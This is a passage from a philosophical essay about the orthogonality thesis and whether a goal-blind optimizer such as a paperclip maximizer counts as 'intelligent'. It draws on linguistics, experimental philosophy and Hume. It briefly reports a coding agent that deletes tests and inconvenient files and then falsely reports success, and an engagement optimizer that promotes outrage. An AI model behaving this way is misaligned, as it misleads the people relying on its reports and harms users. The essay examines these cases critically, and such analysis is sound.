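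Defenders of the orthogonality thesis reasonably reply that they never meant it to establish a probability. They use it to answer people who say that a sufficiently clever machine would be bound to want good things. The probability has to come from the other steps in the argument, especially the claim that engineers may fail to give an agent the right goals. Engineers shape a system's goals only indirectly, and experiments in which training on insecure code made a model misbehave on unrelated questions suggest that the results can be far from what they intended. But Tarsney thinks it unclear whether reliable alignment will be hard, and he mentions work arguing that agents built on language models are easier to align than those built by reinforcement learning. Citing the orthogonality thesis to settle that question is the mistake that critics complain of.

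Two people who both accept that capability does not guarantee good goals (orthogonality) can still reach very different estimates of the risk, because four other uncertain steps remain before the conclusion. If one gives each step a probability of 80%, assuming the earlier ones hold, she puts the chance of catastrophe at about 41%. If the other gives each step 10%, he puts it at 0.01%, so her estimate is about four thousand times his.

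Häggström points out that the argument's conclusion is about a risk, so doubt about a premise lowers that risk but does not eliminate it. He is sceptical that there is a true morality that any sufficiently intelligent agent would discover and obey, but he does not rule it out. Suppose someone gives that idea a probability of 20%, thinks it would remove the danger altogether, and would otherwise put the risk of extinction at 10%. The overall risk is then 8%, which is still alarming. The figure would be higher if the true morality called for hedonium (matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible), because the idea would then not remove the danger.

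But the two premises that Müller and Cannon examined could not have produced the 10% figure. At most, they rule out putting the risk at zero on the ground that intelligent machines are bound to be good. Häggström's own estimate for the next hundred years is roughly 10%, and he says that his reasons for it fill a book.

Critics can make the opposite mistake by arguing that the danger must be remote because the thesis proves only a possibility. Proving that something is possible does not make it less likely. Müller and Cannon do not reason this way. They warn that they could be wrong about the classical argument or have overlooked a better one, and they think the risk is worth investigating anyway because the loss would be so large.

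## Does it matter which meaning the word is given?

Nell and the defender disagree only about whether to call the paperclip maximizer intelligent. If she is making a claim about how people now use the word, a linguist could check it. If she instead thinks people ought to use the word her way, she has to say why that would be better.

### How people use "intelligent"

In everyday speech, being intelligent sometimes seems to require sensible goals and sometimes doesn't. People talk about a brilliant criminal, and nobody objects that a brilliant person wouldn't have chosen crime. But people also say that working eighty hours a week to buy things one has no time to enjoy is an unintelligent way to live, which sounds like a criticism of someone's goals.

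The defender can explain the phrase about the overworked man, who presumably wants to enjoy his life and has chosen a poor way to do it. The phrase would help Nell only if it fit someone whose way of life served his final goals perfectly. The brilliant criminal is not ideal evidence for the defender either, since most criminals want money, which hardly anyone thinks a stupid thing to want. A better example would be a gifted woman who devotes her life to memorising the bus timetables of cities she will never visit. Her friends may well say "What a waste of a good mind", which they wouldn't say unless they thought her mind was good.

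Curry (2021) argues in *Street Smarts* that when people call somebody smart, they mean that the person is better than most at solving intellectual problems that the speaker considers worth solving. He draws on studies of many cultures. The Chewa people of Zambia, for example, associate intelligence with obedience and cooperation. In the Kenyan community of Usenge, where more than 95% of children have parasitic illnesses, the psychologists Robert Sternberg and Elena Grigorenko tested children's knowledge of the herbal medicines they use to treat themselves and others. The children who knew most about the medicines tended to do worse on a vocabulary test in English, the language of their schools. Many families there put little value on schooling, and Curry suggests that a neighbour might explain a girl's constant reading by saying that she had always seemed a bit dull.

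Curry's sense of "intelligent" includes values, but this helps Nell less than it may seem to, because the values are the speaker's and apply to problems rather than to final goals. A speaker who thinks metallurgy, logistics and power generation worth mastering could call the paperclip maximizer intelligent in Curry's sense, whatever it wanted the metal for. Curry also reports that people take good conduct as a sign of high intelligence and the flouting of social norms as a sign of low intelligence. That is closer to what Nell needs, but people can treat one thing as a sign of another without thinking it is part of the same thing, as when they take a tidy desk as a sign of a careful accountant while knowing that some careful accountants are untidy.

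If Curry is right, there may also be no single answer to which side ordinary usage favours. On his view, whether someone counts as intelligent depends on who is speaking, so Nell and the defender could both be using the word correctly.

Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, analysed survey answers from 303 people, mostly academics, in fields such as language processing, machine learning and neuroscience. Respondents chose criteria for intelligence from a list of ten drawn from published definitions and other literature. About 86% chose generalization, meaning success with new kinds of data and situations, about 83% chose reasoning, and about 83% chose adaptability. Only 55% chose goal achievement, the criterion closest to the defender's definition.

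The survey did not list the ability to tell whether a goal is worth achieving, so we can't tell how many people would have chosen it. Its absence is mild evidence that researchers' definitions seldom mention it, but Nell could fairly say that engineers' definitions are a poor guide to what everyone else means. Another 86 people began the survey but didn't finish it, and many of them stopped after describing themselves, when they reached the questions about intelligence. Højer and colleagues suggest that even people interested enough to volunteer may find it hard to specify what they mean by "intelligence".

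### What usage could not settle

Suppose a much better study showed that ordinary speakers use "intelligent" for intelligence-2. Nell could then win the dispute about the word by arguing that intelligence is intelligence-2, that the paperclip maximizer lacks intelligence-2, and therefore that it is not intelligent.

Chalmers, in *Conceptual Analysis and Ordinary Language Philosophy*, explains why winning an argument about a word's meaning changes so little. Suppose a compatibilist proves that "free will" refers to the ability to do what one wants, which people could have even if the past fixed all their choices. An opponent can accept the proof and deny that free will in this sense is what makes people morally responsible. A defender of the orthogonality thesis could likewise give up the word "intelligent" and keep every other opinion.

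According to Chalmers, an argument from the meaning of a word has force only if both sides also share an assumption about the role of what the word refers to. In the debate about free will, both sides assume that free will has something to do with responsibility. Similarly, people who talk about AI often assume that a much more intelligent machine could get its way against people's wishes, and that a more intelligent adviser deserves more trust.

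Changing what "intelligent" means could mislead people who kept drawing the same conclusions from the word. Only intelligence-1 fits the assumption about power, and only intelligence-2 comes close to fitting the assumption about trust. If everyone adopted Nell's definition but still assumed that only an intelligent machine could overpower them, they would conclude that a paperclip maximizer was harmless. If everyone adopted the defender's definition but still assumed that intelligence deserves trust, they might ask a paperclip maximizer to plan the economy.

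Chalmers recommends asking what role one wants a thing to play and then finding out what can play it. For most philosophical words, he expects to find several useful concepts that suit different roles.

### What "truly" adds

Objectors often say that the machine is not *truly* intelligent, which seems to admit that it is intelligent in some sense. Similarly, a critic may say that a successful painter is not truly an artist without denying that he paints. But if someone says that Anna is not truly my second cousin, people will assume there is a mistake in the family tree.

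In 2013, Joshua Knobe, Sandeep Prasada and George Newman proposed that words like "artist" express dual-character concepts. People can apply such a concept by looking for either concrete features or the value that those features usually serve. Guo, Dweck and Markman (2021), in *Gender Categories as Dual-Character Concepts?*, treat "artist" as the standard example. Its concrete side is artistic skill, and its other side is a feeling for beauty.

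Phillips and Plunkett describe in *Are there really any dual-character concepts?* (2023) how the three researchers tested the idea. In one case, participants read about George, who runs experiments and analyses data for a company but has no interest in finding the right answers. On a seven-point scale, they then rated the statement that there is a sense in which George is a scientist, and the statement that, when you think about what it really means to be a scientist, he is not truly one.

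For comparison, the researchers used words that they thought had no such value built in. In one case, Laura works in a pharmacy and does the job properly, but only for the pay. They also used words for natural kinds, such as "zebra", with the case of a zoo animal that has black and white stripes but turns out to have donkey DNA. The average ratings differed by kind of word.

| Kind of word | Example | "There is a sense in which this is an X" | "This is not truly an X" |
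|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-character | Scientist | Just above the midpoint | Just above the midpoint |
| Comparison | Pharmacist | High | Low |
| Natural kind | Zebra | Low | High |

If "intelligent" has two uses, as "scientist" does, Nell and the defender are both using it properly. He judges the machine by its abilities, while she judges it by the value those abilities usually serve, such as living well. She says "truly" to show that she means the second use. She would not be committing the No True Scotsman fallacy, because the word would already have had both uses.

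Phillips and Plunkett doubt that dual-character concepts exist. In their first study, they wrote new stories for the comparison words, which were supposed to have only one use. In one, Laura is a translator who produces a table of contents that lists essays that don't exist and gives the wrong page numbers. For the new stories, participants' average agreement, out of 100, was about 55 that there was a sense in which the word applied and about 62 that it did not truly apply, the same pattern as for "scientist".

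Participants in the second study treated words that were supposed to have two uses as if they had only one. One story described Darryl, a soldier who has a poor sense of direction, takes criticism badly and picks fights with his comrades. For stories like this, participants strongly agreed that the word, here "soldier", applied in a sense, and rejected the statement that it did not truly apply. Phillips and Plunkett admit that they may have picked the wrong faults, since a quarrelsome man might still have whatever value people associate with soldiers.

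To avoid that problem, their third study kept the original stories and changed the setting. Greg paints whatever is in fashion, purely for money. In one version, artists gossiping in a café are asked whether Greg counts as an artist. In the other, a firm of tax attorneys has to decide whether to give his case to the attorney who handles artists. Phillips and Plunkett found that the setting could change whether people showed the two-sided pattern. They think the flexible way people use words in different contexts may explain the results better than a special kind of concept does.

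Nobody seems to have run such an experiment on "intelligent", so no one has shown that it is a dual-character word. *Making Intelligence* (2022) makes the related claim that intelligence is a thick concept, meaning one that both describes and evaluates. Health is another example, since calling an organism healthy describes its condition and also expresses approval of it. The claim explains why people like being called intelligent, but it does not imply that someone could be intelligent in one sense and not truly intelligent in another.

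The missing experiment would be easy to run. Participants would read about the woman with the bus timetables and rate the same two statements about her. Half would be told that a codebreaking agency was deciding whether to recruit her, and half that her friends were discussing how to live. If Phillips and Plunkett are right, the first group should agree that she is intelligent and the second should be more doubtful. That result would suggest that Nell and the defender resemble the café and the tax office, and that each should say what they need the word for.

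### Definitions that keep the praise

The philosopher Charles Stevenson had a less flattering explanation for words like "truly". In a 1938 essay (listed among his early work in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson*), he described persuasive definitions. Many words have both a descriptive meaning, which picks something out, and an emotive meaning, which expresses or arouses a feeling about it. A persuasive definition changes the descriptive meaning but keeps the emotive one, so people come to feel about the new thing as they felt about the old one.

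*Persuasive Definition* gives Stevenson's example of two people discussing a friend. One says the friend lacks culture because he has little education, dull conversation and no subtlety of mind. The other replies that the friend is imaginative, sensitive and original, and so has far deeper culture than many better-educated people. The two may agree about what the friend is like. The second speaker wants his listener to admire imagination as much as the listener already admires education, and tries to bring this about by applying the admired word "culture" to it. Aldous Huxley mocked the same device, observing that a diehard will tell you that conservatism is true socialism.

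By Stevenson's account, Nell may be doing this too. People already admire intelligence, so if she persuades them that true intelligence includes choosing worthwhile goals, they will admire good judgement more and a paperclip maximizer less. Pinker's phrase "artificially stupid" works in much the same way, but as an insult.

Defenders can do it as well. Defining intelligence as skill at reaching goals gives ruthless optimizers the respect that people used to give wise old judges. Häggström contrasts human beings, who keep changing their aims because of "the confusion that comes with the human condition", with machines that have a clear insight into their final goals. His point about machines may be correct, but "confusion" and "insight" are not neutral words, and they could lead a reader to find the paperclip maximizer more impressive than a human being. In the survey by Højer and colleagues,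 the minority of respondents who wanted to build intelligent systems were more likely to call existing systems intelligent. They may have entered the field because they already thought so, but people do have a motive to define intelligence generously when the definition would cover their own product.

A persuasive definition can be honest. The man who praises his friend's imagination may be right that people overrate education. But he ought to argue for that, because a definition is not a reason to admire anything. Nell likewise has to show that judgement about goals deserves admiration and that a machine without it deserves none. Nearly everyone will grant the first claim, but many chess players would dispute the second.

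### Hume on talents and virtues

David Hume dealt with a very similar dispute in the eighteenth century. His contemporaries distinguished virtues such as honesty from talents such as good sense, and argued about whether a talent could be a virtue. In *Of some Verbal Disputes*, an appendix to his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, Hume called the question grammatical and declared that, "being merely verbal", it "cannot possibly be of any importance". *Talents, Abilities and Virtues* (Attfield 1971) points out that Hume had already complained in his *Treatise* about how writers classified good sense and judgement.

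Hume tried several ways of separating virtues from other good qualities and found that each one failed. If virtues are the good qualities that people choose to have, then courage and patience hardly qualify, since people have little choice about them. If they are the good qualities that lead to action, then prudence and discretion are virtues too, although people usually call them intellectual qualities. If they are the qualities of the heart, which come with a feeling, then frugality and hard work don't count.

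He also thought that the line made little difference to what people feel. A man squirms at the memory of his own stupidity much as he does at that of his bad behaviour. People admire great abilities even in someone they detest, and Hume quoted historians who did so. In a single passage, Livy praised Hannibal's great prudence in danger and condemned his inhuman cruelty and complete disregard for oaths. Livy evidently saw nothing odd in praising a man's mind while condemning his character, so the defender can cite him as early support for the idea that a criminal can be brilliant.

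Hume did find one connection between the two kinds of praise. He wrote that nobody would call someone "a man of great virtue, but an egregious blockhead", except as a joke. So people expect a very good man to have some sense. Nell's argument depends on the reverse, that people expect a very clever man to have some goodness, and Livy's Hannibal is evidence against that.

Hume's conclusion that the line does not matter is harder to accept. He admitted that different good qualities produce different kinds of approval, and said that Caesar's character inspires love and Cato's esteem. He thought people would like to have a friend like Caesar but to be like Cato themselves, so the two kinds of approval lead people to want different things. Esteem for Hannibal's prudence would not lead anyone to lend him money, but a word that blurred the difference between kinds of approval could.

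His own history of the dispute supports this objection. He blamed theologians for the line between virtues and talents. He said they treated morals like civil law, with rewards and punishments, and so had to care whether a quality was voluntary. But judges have to care about that too, because they should not punish people for being slow. The line may matter a great deal to someone who has to decide what to do about a particular person, even if it looks arbitrary to a philosopher cataloguing admirable qualities.

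### Negotiating over a word

In *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (2013), David Plunkett and Tim Sundell offer an explanation of why people fight over such lines. They argue that two people can mean different things by a word and still really disagree, because each is also recommending a way of using it. They call this metalinguistic negotiation. In one of their examples, taken from the philosopher Peter Ludlow, sports fans argue about whether the racehorse Secretariat was an athlete. The fans agree about how fast he ran but disagree about whether a horse should be eligible for the honours that go with the word.

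Chalmers acknowledges something similar about words like "torture" and "terrorism". He says that philosophers can distinguish senses of these words, but that the words keep their power outside philosophy. If a community decides that an interrogation method counts as torture, its attitude to that method may change dramatically, so which methods to count is a serious practical question. Plunkett places such questions in a field he calls conceptual ethics. *Conceptual Engineering and Conceptual Ethics* (Burgess, Cappelen and Plunkett, 2020) describes the field as covering which concepts people should use, what they should mean by their words, and when they should avoid certain words altogether.

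On this view, Nell is recommending that people withhold an honour from machines that don't examine their goals. She and the defender could sensibly argue about whether that would be a good policy, even though they agree about everything the machines do.

An obvious objection is that Nell would deny that she is proposing how to use a word. She thinks she is talking about a machine, and she would be offended by the suggestion. Her evidence concerns what the machine lacks, and she doesn't mention whether one usage is more convenient than another. It seems presumptuous to tell people that they are having a different argument from the one they think they are having.

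Plunkett and Sundell can reply that people are often wrong about what they are arguing about. The sports fans might also insist that they are discussing a horse rather than a word. A fair test would be to offer Nell a deal in which the defender describes the machine as "extremely capable" in everything he writes, and adds each time that nobody should trust it to choose goals. If Nell is satisfied, she was negotiating and has got what she wanted. If she says that the machine still isn't *really* intelligent and that he has missed the point, their account doesn't fit her.

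### Choosing between the two usages

The strongest reason for the defender's usage is Bostrom's, that skill at finding means to a goal bears most directly on what a system would do. Someone guarding a power station wants to know whether a machine could get through the fence, and that doesn't depend on whether the machine's goal is a good one.

Using "intelligence" to mean intelligence-2 could also lead people to the wrong remedy. Chang, who wants to keep "intelligence" for the pursuit of goals and "wisdom" for questioning them, gives the example of social media platforms that maximize the time people spend on them. If outrage holds people's attention, a platform's system learns to promote it. Chang observes that such a system "is not incompetent", because it is doing what its objective rewards. If the platform's managers decide that the system lacks intelligence, they will probably install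 a more powerful one, which will be even better at promoting outrage.

Chang's other example is less clear. Someone tells a coding agent to clean up a project's code repository, and the agent deletes tests and inconvenient files and reports success. A more capable agent might have realised that the programmer wanted to keep the tests, so more intelligence-1 might help here. It would not help if the agent knew what the programmer wanted but was pursuing something else. The distinction between the two usages therefore matters in practice when an engineer is diagnosing a fault, because an engineer with only one word for both faults could easily confuse them.

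Intelligence in the defender's sense is also easier to measure. Chang says that there are benchmarks for intelligence but at best a collection of cases for wisdom. To measure intelligence-2, examiners would first have to agree on which goals are worth pursuing, so a moral disagreement between them would become a disagreement about the candidate's score.

The best argument on Nell's side is that the word "intelligence" can mislead people even when a writer has defined it. Bostrom said that he meant only skill at finding means, but a health minister who reads that a system is superintelligent will probably not check the definition. She may let the system decide which hospitals to close, because she assumes, as people ordinarily do, that very intelligent advisers usually know best. If people used the word only for systems that can judge goals, that assumption would do much less harm, because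 builders would have to show that a system had good judgement before they could advertise it as intelligent.

*Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) argues that the meaning given to the word affects what engineers aim for. If researchers treat intelligence as only the ability to find means, they will tend to build agents that pursue their designers' goals and cannot question them. If they also counted the ability to tell which goals are worthwhile, they might build agents that could disagree with an assignment and work out with people what to do. The paper concludes that which of these futures is better is "a question of values".

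The choice of word matters less than the choice of machine. People who would welcome an agent that refuses to help a dictator, and people who worry about an agent that refuses to let anyone correct it, can all say what they want engineers to build without using the word "intelligent". The word matters mostly because research programmes take their names from it, and a name can influence which abilities people think of testing.

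Nell's usage can falsely reassure people that an unintelligent machine must be harmless. It also creates a problem if people let builders certify their own products, because a builder could claim that its system had excellent judgement simply because it gave agreeable answers to questions about ethics.

In the introduction to Burgess and colleagues' book, Herman Cappelen says people can put up with a defective concept, abandon it, improve it, or replace it for certain purposes. For "intelligence", replacement looks the most promising. People who forecast what machines will do can talk about "capability", people who decide what to entrust to a machine can talk about "judgement", and everyone else can keep using "intelligence" as they do now, including for criminals. Neither "capability" nor "judgement" is perfectly clear, but readers are much less likely to confuse the two than to confuse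 one kind of intelligence with another.

The choice matters most in law, where people cannot ignore a dispute over a word. Suppose a treaty banned building superintelligent machines. If its drafters had adopted Nell's definition, a company could build a paperclip maximizer and truthfully argue that the machine was legal because it never questioned its goal. If they had adopted the defender's definition, the treaty would ban both the paperclip maximizer and an equally capable machine with excellent judgement, which some governments might want to allow. If they had left the word undefined, a court would have to choose. Drafters can avoid the problem by listing the abilities they want to restrict in a machine, such as breaking into computer networks or copying itself without permission, and stating separately what a builder must prove about its goals.
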